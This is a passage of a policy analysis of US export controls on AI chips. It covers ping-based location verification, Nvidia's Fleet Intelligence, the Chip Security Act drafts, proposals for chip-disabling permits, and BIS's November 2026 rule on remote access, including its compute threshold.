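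Using more landmark servers improves precision. Each one gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News, so the method can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. A signal travels 32 km and back in only about a third of a millisecond, which helps explain why precision is hard to achieve.

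IAPS considers the method less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls. That seems right for Malaysia, which is far from China, but northern Vietnam is a harder case. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China completely. That leaves little time for network equipment to relay the messages or for the chip to sign its reply. The method could therefore fail to show that a chip in Hanoi was outside China, even if the chip was where its owner declared.

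A rough location is often enough to detect large-scale smuggling. When Nvidia's auditors could not find all of Megaspeed's chips, a ping could have helped show whether the connected ones were in Malaysia or China, though not which Malaysian warehouse each one was in.

### What would it cost?

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that met its conditions, physical inspections and ping-based checks. For each scenario, it modelled each method's cost and how many diverted chips the method would be expected to detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. CSET also found that ping-based checks scale better as the number of chips grows.

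Suppose, using invented figures, that a ping system costs $5 million a year and flags 5,000 diverted chips, or 1,000 per million dollars. If an inspection costs $20,000, a million dollars pays for 50 visits, and each visit would have to find an average of 20 missing chips to match the ping system. Many sites would have none missing. The ping system's landmark servers can also check many more chips at little extra cost, while each new data centre needs another visit.

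Each scenario is a combination of assumed values, not an observation, so the number of scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their unanimous result does suggest that the ranking doesn't depend on one lucky choice of numbers. But nobody is publicly known to have tested a ping system on a large number of smuggled chips, so its real detection rate is unknown. If smugglers found a cheap way to defeat it, the comparison with inspections could change.

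Counting chips per dollar also ignores the quality of the evidence. A late reply gives investigators a lead, while an inspector can question staff and see whether a warehouse is empty. CSET therefore recommends inspections as a follow-up. Avellar similarly proposes starting with timing checks and following up on anything odd with a video or on-site inspection. This would let BIS save its few inspectors for the most suspicious sites.

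IAPS estimated in 2024 that a version using only software would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET called the cost "non-trivial", but the two are probably describing systems of different scope. A few landmark servers are cheap, but it costs more to keep a record of where every chip should be, deal with false alarms and investigate real ones.

BIS would struggle to do this work alone. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, more than twice its 2025 budget, but Avellar doubts that even this would be enough. She also describes BIS's technology as outdated. She suggests that exporters or independent auditors could do some of the checks. BIS would have to accredit the auditors, and no system for this exists yet.

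### Is it technically feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the chip-tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, says that in private technical discussions the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026)).

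Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, and he admits that Nvidia never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to journalists who asked it to confirm his account. But the technical evidence mostly supports him. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of timing checks using Nvidia's H100 chips, which can already prove their identity with a signature. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only need to update the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, because the communication hardware is already there.

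A demonstration with a cooperative owner shows that the timing works, but not that the method works against a determined smuggler. To account for this uncertainty, CSET recommends letting companies begin with any method that meets the four conditions, so that they can test different ones. BIS could later require whichever works best, or keep the rules flexible.

Nvidia now has location software covering more than 100,000 chips. This seems to weaken the objection, made in a May 2025 Tech Policy Press article, that real-time tracking was "simply not feasible at scale".

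### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia announced the software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It began as an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips' performance across data centres, and it could indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* explains that the tool uses signal delays and telemetry, the operating data that servers report.

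Nvidia gradually moved towards requiring the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds, such as Megaspeed, are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Customers would use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue to check some sites in person after delivery.

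The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), so price should not be an obstacle. But Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Until it does, the announcement's effect is hard to predict.

The tool also still covers only a small share of the world's AI computing power. Even if 100,000 covered chips were all as powerful as a B200, they would amount to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of the world total at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures.

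Another weakness is a conflict of interest. The customers who run the tool might want to hide a diversion, and Nvidia, which designs it, earns money from selling to them. To avoid this conflict, CSET recommends that an independent organisation certified by BIS operate the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports. Nvidia's plan lacks that safeguard so far, although BIS audits could provide some outside scrutiny.

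### Trackers hidden in shipments

Avellar notes that timing checks reveal little about where chips are during shipping and storage, before anyone has installed them. Smugglers often act at this stage, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did.

US authorities have reportedly covered part of this gap with a much older technique, secretly putting tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought were likely to be diverted to China. The shipments included products from Dell, Supermicro, Nvidia and AMD. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes the August 2025 Reuters report, which relied on two people with direct knowledge of the practice.

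Hidden trackers can show investigators a shipment's route and every stop along it, which pinging the chip later can't. They don't need the buyer's cooperation, and the buyer can't prepare for them as it could for an announced inspection. But investigators have to pick the right shipment beforehand, so trackers are better for building a case against a known suspect than for finding unknown smugglers. A tracker in the packaging also becomes useless once someone throws the packaging away. Now that the practice is public, careful smugglers will presumably look for trackers.

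Semiconductor Engineering describes another possible method, in which equipment checks which devices are around it. If the devices around a chip suddenly changed, the chip might have been moved, or a technician might have replaced a faulty server. The change could help an inspector decide where to look, but it wouldn't show where the chip had gone.

### Chips that the checks miss

New location checks would do little about the chips already in China. Their owners have no reason to install a firmware update that would expose them. Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports that Nvidia supports attestation, the signed self-reporting that Fleet Intelligence uses, only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The H100 demonstration suggests that this is partly a limit of Nvidia's product, not of the older chips. Even so, Epoch AI's estimates suggest that most of the chips smuggled to China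 in 2024 and 2025 were older than Blackwell.

Someone holding a new chip can avoid the check by keeping it offline. Large groups of AI chips can train a model without an internet connection, as long as they can communicate with each other. A regulator could treat silence as a warning sign, but chips also go silent when they break down or sit in a warehouse. Suppose 2,000 chips in a fleet of 100,000 are silent for innocent reasons, and another 500 because smugglers have disconnected them. Only one in five silent chips would then be smuggled, and investigators would need some other way to decide which to look for first.

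A chip's failure to reply still gives the regulator some information. If 3,000 chips from a single order stop replying in the same week, a breakdown is an unlikely explanation. Staying offline also makes the chips harder for a smuggler to rent out and update. Feldgoise told Tavenner that such difficulties could deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know exactly how much.

Remote use is a bigger gap, because a ping shows where a chip is but not who is using it. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it, and the chip will pass every location check. ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power that Chinese companies can use abroad is higher than Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China. Officials need the cloud companies' customer records to find out who is using the rented chips.

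## Should the law require security mechanisms on exported chips?

Nvidia has announced that it will require some foreign customers to use location software, but no law obliges it to, and it could reverse that decision. The Chip Security Act would require checks on exported AI chips. Negotiators included a version in the annual defence bill, whose text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December 2026, but it had not become law as of 9 December.

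### How the bill changed

Bill Foster, the Illinois Democrat who says Nvidia privately accepts that tracking is feasible, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and for stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he later co-sponsored, required only the tracking. Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate in May 2025. According to FDD Action (2026), the Republican Bill Huizenga introduced the House version on 15 May, with Foster as co-lead.

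The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks, without specifying the technology. Transformer reported that in July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress passed anything. Later versions of the bill were looser.

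| Version | What exported chips would need | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill, May 2025 | Location verification | 180 days |
| Draft amendment, August 2025 | A security mechanism that permits location verification | One year |
| House committee version, March 2026 | A mechanism that can show whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable | One year |
| Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | The same kind of mechanism, as far as Commerce's own study recommends | One year |

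A July 2025 draft in the US House of Representatives had already moved beyond location checks alone by broadening the definition of a mechanism to include physical measures such as on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Rehman offers no direct evidence.

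A small change of wording in 2026 may matter more than the extra months. Under the March version, Commerce would have to require reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June amendment, it would have to do so only "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that it writes itself, so a department that disliked the mandate could recommend very little.

Faisal says the December version instructs Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the choice of methods remains. Huizenga's amendment is a good guide to how such a mandate would work, though negotiators may have changed the details since June.

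### What the June amendment would require

Huizenga offered his text as an amendment to the House defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment covers the chips in entry 3A090 of the control list, computers and other products in related entries, and anything that works in much the same way. It exempts chips that companies neither design nor market for data centres, as well as ordinary central processors and most network switches. It places duties on designers such as Nvidia, but not on a foundry that only manufactures the chip.

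Commerce could accept any of these as a chip security mechanism:

- Regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
- Regular statements from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for every chip. An American company would also have to show that it keeps secure, continuous control of the chips, including repair and disposal.
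- Ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server.
- Any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning an arms-embargoed country or another that Commerce names.

Commerce would choose among these options and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a statement from Microsoft about a data centre it runs itself in Ireland, but require pings for a new cloud company in Malaysia. That would be sensible, because the options differ greatly in strength. CSET judged that only physical inspections and pings currently meet its four conditions. A company's statement about its own stock is reliable only if the company is honest and keeps good records.

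Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, rightly points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced, and a buyer who knows the date can prepare. The Supermicro defendants allegedly did this with dummy servers. The amendment would neither prohibit Commerce from ordering surprise visits nor require it to do so.

The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. If it became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report its recommended mechanisms to Congress by late July 2027, propose a rule by late September and issue the final rule by the end of the year. It would then have until the end of 2028 to study stronger, "enhanced" mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them if it thought them appropriate. Rehman worries that AI may advance faster than this timetable, though Commerce could act before the deadlines.

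The reporting duty has also weakened. The August 2025 draft (US House of Representatives, 2025) would have made Commerce impose a notification requirement on companies with export licences. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" one. Companies might then have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still outside the destinations of concern, after having reasonable time to check or repair it. Reportable failures would include signs that someone had disabled or spoofed the mechanism.

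Commerce could waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export control powers had not dealt with the problem of plentiful foreign chips. It would have to consult three other departments and give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to justify the decision. The conditions for a waiver would be hard to meet today because Chinese companies can't make enough AI chips even for their own market, but they could become easier to meet if Huawei began exporting in large numbers.

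### Why supporters want a mandate

The main argument for a requirement is that BIS has few inspectors, and failed checks would give them leads. The Heritage Foundation complains that once the most important American chips leave the factory, "we have no idea where they go".

The June amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, sells, distributes or guards the chips. This may be the amendment's most useful part, because when Nvidia's auditors could not find all of Megaspeed's chips, there was no official record to compare with their count.

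Under a voluntary scheme, the customers who most need checking have the strongest reason to refuse. Such a scheme also penalises careful sellers. If Nvidia insists on tracking and a competitor doesn't, a dishonest buyer will go to the competitor. A law would apply the same rule to both companies.

Supporters also argue that checks would make it safer to sell more chips abroad. The July 2025 version predicted that better detection would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to more countries. For instance, if a buyer's chips regularly pass a check, BIS could relax for that buyer the licence rules it imposed on Malaysia in November 2026.

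But the June amendment only requires Commerce to report any recommendations it has for relaxing the rules. Exporters would have to pay for the mechanisms whether or not BIS gave them anything in return. The argument would be much stronger if Congress attached a definite benefit, such as a deadline for deciding licence applications from buyers who pass.

The amendment would also require the Pentagon to report every year on how China's Rocket Force, which operates the country's missiles, uses AI and exploits access to American and allied chips. These reports could improve the wider debate by helping to show how much the chips strengthen Chinese forces.

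### Cost and feasibility

Opponents say the technology is unproven. The trade associations want companies to have "validated" it "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system on that scale without deploying it. The objection is fair, but a small, inexpensive trial could still expose problems. Commerce could run one by starting with a few high-risk countries, since the June amendment lets it vary requirements by region.

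The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require location checks that involve physical changes, and a firmware update could be enough for Nvidia's chips. IAPS estimated that a full system could be ready in as little as six months. Some critics of the original bill argued that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, which would be a serious problem if the mandate required new hardware.

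The equipment would be cheap compared with the chips. IAPS estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each:

100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million

The same money would buy about 75 to 370 chips at the average price of Megaspeed's chips. Staff for record-keeping and investigations could easily cost more than the servers. Companies that chose audits over pings would also pay separately for each site.

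### Privacy, security and foreign trust

A timing check doesn't expose the data a chip is processing. The commercial information is more sensitive, because a full record would show how many chips each company owns and roughly where they are.

The June amendment is inconsistent with the Action Fund's assurance that companies would keep the location data and report only credible evidence of wrongdoing. Under the amendment, Commerce could keep its own central record, and a reporting rule could apply even when a chip only fails to confirm that it is in a permitted place. Officials would have to explain how the rules apply in countries with strict data laws and allow those countries some flexibility. A foreign buyer would still be right to assume that the US government could find out where its chips are.

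New software can also create security holes. If thousands of chips run the same location software, an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to use it against all of them. The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. But the only study of new vulnerabilities it specifically requires is part of the work on enhanced mechanisms, which could finish a year after the first mechanisms become compulsory. It would be safer to do that study first.

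Estimates of how many foreign buyers a mandate would drive away are still guesswork. Huawei could gain from their distrust, but Transformer notes that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale in 2025. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad suggests that the company now thinks many customers will tolerate some tracking. They may feel differently about a system the US government can compel, but most currently have no equally good alternative.

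### Would smugglers simply avoid it?

The amendment would require a mechanism only when a chip is exported, so it would not apply to chips inside the United States. A smuggler who lies on the export papers is unlikely to install a mechanism first, so the rule might not have caught Alan Hao Hsu's falsely described shipments.

Nvidia could close much of this gap by installing the same firmware on every chip at the factory, though the amendment wouldn't require it to. Doing so would probably also be simpler than keeping separate versions for American and foreign customers.

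A smuggler could also keep chips offline. The bill's supporters consider the audit option useful here, because some legitimate data centres are also cut off from the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that on-site audits would let these data centres comply without connecting their chips. Commerce could therefore require every owner to either keep their chips responding to pings or admit inspectors, and an owner who did neither would have no good excuse.

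### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

Disabling mechanisms limit what a chip can do, unlike location checks, which only provide information. The best-known type is a kill switch, a remote command that shuts the chip down. Geofencing lets a chip work only in approved places, and throttling reduces its speed.

Foster's original idea of stopping unlicensed chips from starting up could work like this:

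1. A licensing body issues a digital permit for one particular chip, with an expiry date, and signs it with a secret key.
2. When the chip starts, its firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and the date.
3. If the permit is missing, false or out of date, the chip refuses to start or runs slowly.

To enforce the date, the chip would also need a clock that its owner can't turn back. It would also have to repeat the check while running, because otherwise the owner could avoid the check by never switching the chip off.

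Renewable permits would work much better than a ping against smuggled chips that are kept offline. If permits lasted 90 days, a stolen chip would stop working within about three months, even if nobody found it. But the permits could also badly harm lawful users. An attacker who stole the signing key or blocked renewals, or an official who made a mistake, might shut down thousands of chips at once. Every foreign buyer would also depend on the US government's continued goodwill.

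When Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025, the company said its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and argued that both were bad ideas. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees backdoors and location tracking as the same problem, because either could make foreign customers trust it less. They are technically different, since timing checks can verify a chip's location without a kill switch or backdoor. But a customer required by American law to accept firmware updates may reasonably wonder what a later update will do, whatever it was promised about the first version.

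The Chip Security Act has not required kill switches. According to CSIS, an earlier draft prohibited features that could disable a chip "without due process" and left throttling for later study. The June wording is weaker, saying only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or anything else that may hinder a chip's functions. Commerce would also have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and could later require enhanced mechanisms.

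A future administration might try to use that power to limit what chips can do, but its legal case would be awkward because Congress would have named kill switches and geofencing as features it was not asking for. An outright ban on them would be clearer and would reassure foreign buyers more. Press accounts of the December text mention tracking and monitoring chips, but not disabling them. Foster's 2025 plan appears to be the clearest proposal by an American lawmaker to stop smuggled chips from working, and his colleagues have not taken it up.

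### Who supports the bill, and who stands to gain

The bill has strong support in both parties. At the December hearing, Elizabeth Warren said any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reported that a group of companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology had endorsed the bill. These companies know a lot about the practical problems, but they also sell the kind of service that a mandate would make more chip companies buy, so their support is weak evidence that the benefits exceed the costs.

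The Semiconductor Industry Association has the opposite interest, since its members would have to comply. In March 2026 it called the requirements "potentially infeasible", which is hard to reconcile with what Nvidia, its best-known member, has said. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, which reported that Nvidia's private admission of feasibility went further than anything it had said in public. The difference may be smaller than that, because the Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

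Nvidia had not endorsed the bill when Transformer examined it in 2025, and was reportedly still lobbying against it in September 2026. Nvidia now promises to track chips itself, so its remaining objection is probably about who controls the tracking. Under its own programme, Nvidia decides which customers to check and what happens when a check fails, but the bill would give those decisions to Commerce, which could punish violations under export control law.

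By August 2026, according to Semafor, the White House opposed all three chip bills, while three conservative groups were urging House leaders to put them in the defence bill. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had earlier confirmed that the administration was exploring location checks, as its AI Action Plan proposed. The administration may like the technology but not want Congress to dictate how to use it.

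President Trump could reject the chip measures only by vetoing the whole defence bill. But if the bill passes on terms like those of June, his Commerce Department would write the recommendations, choose the mechanisms and decide whether companies have to report failures. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that location checks make sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. Congress can require Commerce to issue a rule, but would find it much harder to make a reluctant department choose a strict one.

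## Should barred companies also be stopped from renting chips?

Location checks don't stop barred companies from renting chips. Until November 2026, a company in Beijing could generally rent a chip in Malaysia legally, even one it would have needed a US licence to buy. BIS now requires a licence for large rentals to Chinese companies, but has not banned them. It imposes this requirement indirectly, by controlling the chips that go into data centres.

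### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that go to someone else, and a customer who rents a chip never receives it. In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein. BIS also did not count it as an export if a foreign customer used a program on an American server without downloading it or receiving any code.

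This distinction works badly for AI because a developer can train a model on rented chips, then copy it home and run it on whatever chips it has there.

Chinese developers heavily used data centres in Southeast Asia. Typically, a company in Singapore or Malaysia buys the servers, installs them locally and rents them to a Chinese customer. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed as running this kind of business. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. The drives held data for training an AI model on about 300 rented Nvidia servers.

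ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about a million H100-equivalents abroad, slightly more than its figures for smuggled and legally imported chips combined. If that is right, rules that cover only shipments miss a large part of China's supply.

### Is renting as dangerous as buying?

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". It argues that Chinese companies could use rented computing power to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. A model trained on rented chips is as capable as one trained on chips the developer owns.

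But renting leaves outsiders with more control than selling. The operator can cut off a customer, and the chips stay in a country that American investigators may be able to visit. China's armed forces would also take a risk by running secret work on a foreign company's servers. These are good reasons to prefer renting if the main worry is direct military use, but they matter much less if the aim is to slow Chinese AI companies in general, because a commercial developer can do most of its work on rented chips.

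BIS has taken a middle position. It will review applications for rentals case by case, with no presumed outcome, but if a Chinese company wants to buy advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS presumes that it will refuse.

### Earlier attempts

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was mainly a way to collect information. It covered only American providers and their foreign resellers, so it would not have applied to an independent foreign operator such as Megaspeed. Commerce had not finalised it when President Biden left office a year later.

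BIS also issued guidance. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it added a warning sign for cloud companies in the United States in January 2025. The sign covers providers that train an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then hand over the model's weights. In May 2025 BIS warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew their chips would be used to train models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rentals remained legal.

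The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote access. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in 2025, telling Congress that the existing rules let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House had passed it by mid-November 2026, but it was not yet law.

### The November rule

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", meaning that BIS put it into force before asking for comments. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual consultation (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

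The rule's origin is also unusual. A Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and told BIS to issue it. (Federal documents now call AI "Super Intelligence.") In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS seems to have wanted to distance itself from the rule, which it now has to enforce.

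The Nvidia scandal probably affected the remote access rule's timing more than its content. By 12 November, the day Jensen Huang resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule was nearly ready.

The main provision, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will give "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. In January 2025, Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 countries in that group, including China, Russia and Iran.

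A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP, the measure of arithmetic power that BIS uses for chips. Morrison Foerster explains several details that make the limit harder to avoid:

- **Linked data centres count together.** Data centres are linked if their operators network them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **Indirect access counts.** An operator can't escape by renting to a Singaporean reseller that it knows will rent the chips to a Chinese developer.
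- **A change of use counts.** If a data centre imports chips for local customers and later rents them to Chinese companies above the limit, it needs a licence at that point.
- **There is no minimum share of American content.** Export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a little controlled American content. A foreign server with these chips inside gets no such exemption.

The change-of-use provision is possible because US rules define a transfer within a foreign country to include a new use for the same item, even if the item doesn't move. The chip must still be abroad, so the licence requirement doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

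BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose products or posts for each user, because it considers them less of a threat. The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business, but the same chips can train language models. Suppose a Chinese video company rents 5,000 H100s for recommendations and needs only 3,000 at night. It could train a language model on the other 2,000, and the operator might not notice unless it monitored what the customer ran.

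### How much is 12 million TPP?

Nvidia lists the H100's dense speed at eight bits as 1,979 trillion operations per second, so

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

That is about 95 standard servers with eight chips each. A White House estimate from January 2025, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, gives the same result. It equates 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, and 12 million TPP is about 45% of that, or about 760 chips.

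Operators often buy newer chips as complete racks. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack contains 72 Blackwell chips and performs 720,000 trillion dense four-bit operations per second (720 petaflops), so its TPP is 720,000 × 4 = 2,880,000. The GB300 version reaches 1,080 petaflops.

| Equipment | TPP per unit | Units that reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2,880,000 | 4.2 |
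| GB300 NVL72 rack | 4,320,000 | 2.8 |

So an operator could rent out four whole GB200 racks, or two GB300 racks, without passing the limit. About 200 of the GB300's chips reach the limit, compared with 222 B300s, because they run slightly faster in these racks than the B300 does on an eight-chip board.

This limit is tiny by industry standards. The 136,000 chips that Megaspeed reportedly imported would be roughly 180 times the limit even if they were all H100s. The 300 servers in the suitcase story would be about three times the limit, assuming each held eight chips as powerful as an H100.

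A patient developer could still do serious work below the limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model it released in December 2024, on H800s, which match the H100 at this kind of arithmetic. On 758 H100s, the same training would take

2,800,000 ÷ 758 ≈ 3,700 hours,

or about five months. The leading models of late 2026 are much more demanding, but developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power. If BIS leaves the limit at 12 million, the models that a company can train without a licence will keep improving.

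### Five more countries, and fewer options for foundries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. BIS believes these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need this country licence if the supplier files monthly reports. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without one, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply. But if Microsoft wanted to rent more than 12 million TPP from that data centre to Chinese companies, the supplier would still need a licence under the rental provision.

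The exclusion is sensible in that BIS can investigate and punish American companies more easily. It also gives those companies a commercial advantage over local cloud companies. The monthly reports show where chips go only if the companies know and tell the truth.

BIS has warned that it may also act against countries that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from them, for example, or impose new licence requirements.

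The remaining change tightens the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025, which presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. BIS has given chip designers that it has not approved or authorised fewer ways to overcome this presumption. Their options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Singapore now faces licence requirements, so an unapproved designer there will have fewer options than one in a country that doesn't. This should make it harder for a company that can no longer rent Nvidia chips to get its own design made through a front company in a third country.

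### What happens to existing rentals?

Data centres already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This is more a threat to their future chip deliveries than a threat of a fine, probably because BIS has little direct power over a foreign company that already has its hardware.

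It is less clear whether rentals before November 2026 were legal. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims on this "significant but contestable assertions", but Wiley Rein states that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving this kind of remote access. An operator that rented to an ordinary commercial developer had good reason to rely on what BIS said in 2009 and 2014. Punishing it now would look unfair and be hard to defend, unless it knew that its customer was working on weapons or that its chips had reached it illegally.

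### Can operators comply, and can customers avoid the limit?

BIS expects chip exporters, foundries and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. In effect, this extends customer identification to foreign data centres, which the 2024 proposal mostly left out. Megaspeed, whose owner on paper is Singaporean, shows how hard these checks will be.

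Operators may also have to reorganise their data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest. Cloud companies save money by moving work to whichever chips are free, so separation would raise their costs. Large companies with compliance departments can absorb these costs more easily than new ones.

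A determined customer could get around the limit by splitting its work among several operators. If a Chinese developer rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, it would have 7,000 chips, but each operator would be below the limit and might not know about the other nine.

Splitting the work slows training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. It matters much less for running finished models, since each chip or server can answer different users. The rule will therefore probably limit the training of large models more than their everyday use, though BIS says it wants to limit both. To catch customers who spread their work, BIS would need to combine the records of many operators, and it has not announced a system for this.

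### Lost business and the choice of countries

Malaysia has benefited from Chinese customers. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). If operators turn Chinese companies away, some data-centre capacity may go unused, at least until other customers take it. The short-term loss for American suppliers may be small. Chinese companies could switch to Huawei's chips, but Huawei can't meet demand even in China, and Nvidia can sell elsewhere because AI chips are scarce worldwide.

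The evidence for including Malaysia and Singapore is strong. Megaspeed bought chips through one for use in the other, and the trade figures for servers sent from Malaysia to China don't match. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, since none of the large public smuggling cases went through it. Smugglers were already looking at Europe by early December, so any fixed list will soon be out of date. The Commerce Secretary's power to add countries helps, but it also means a data-centre investor in, say, India can't be sure the rules will stay the same.

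### Replies and possible changes

Malaysia's government first told its data-centre operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported on 18 November that officials would notify 117 approved projects once Washington formally communicated the requirements. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wanted the US to clarify the licences and the rules on serving third parties.

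By 1 December he was complaining that Malaysia lacked the records to help. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. The request was reasonable, since Washington has threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion and a government can hardly stop buyers it can't identify.

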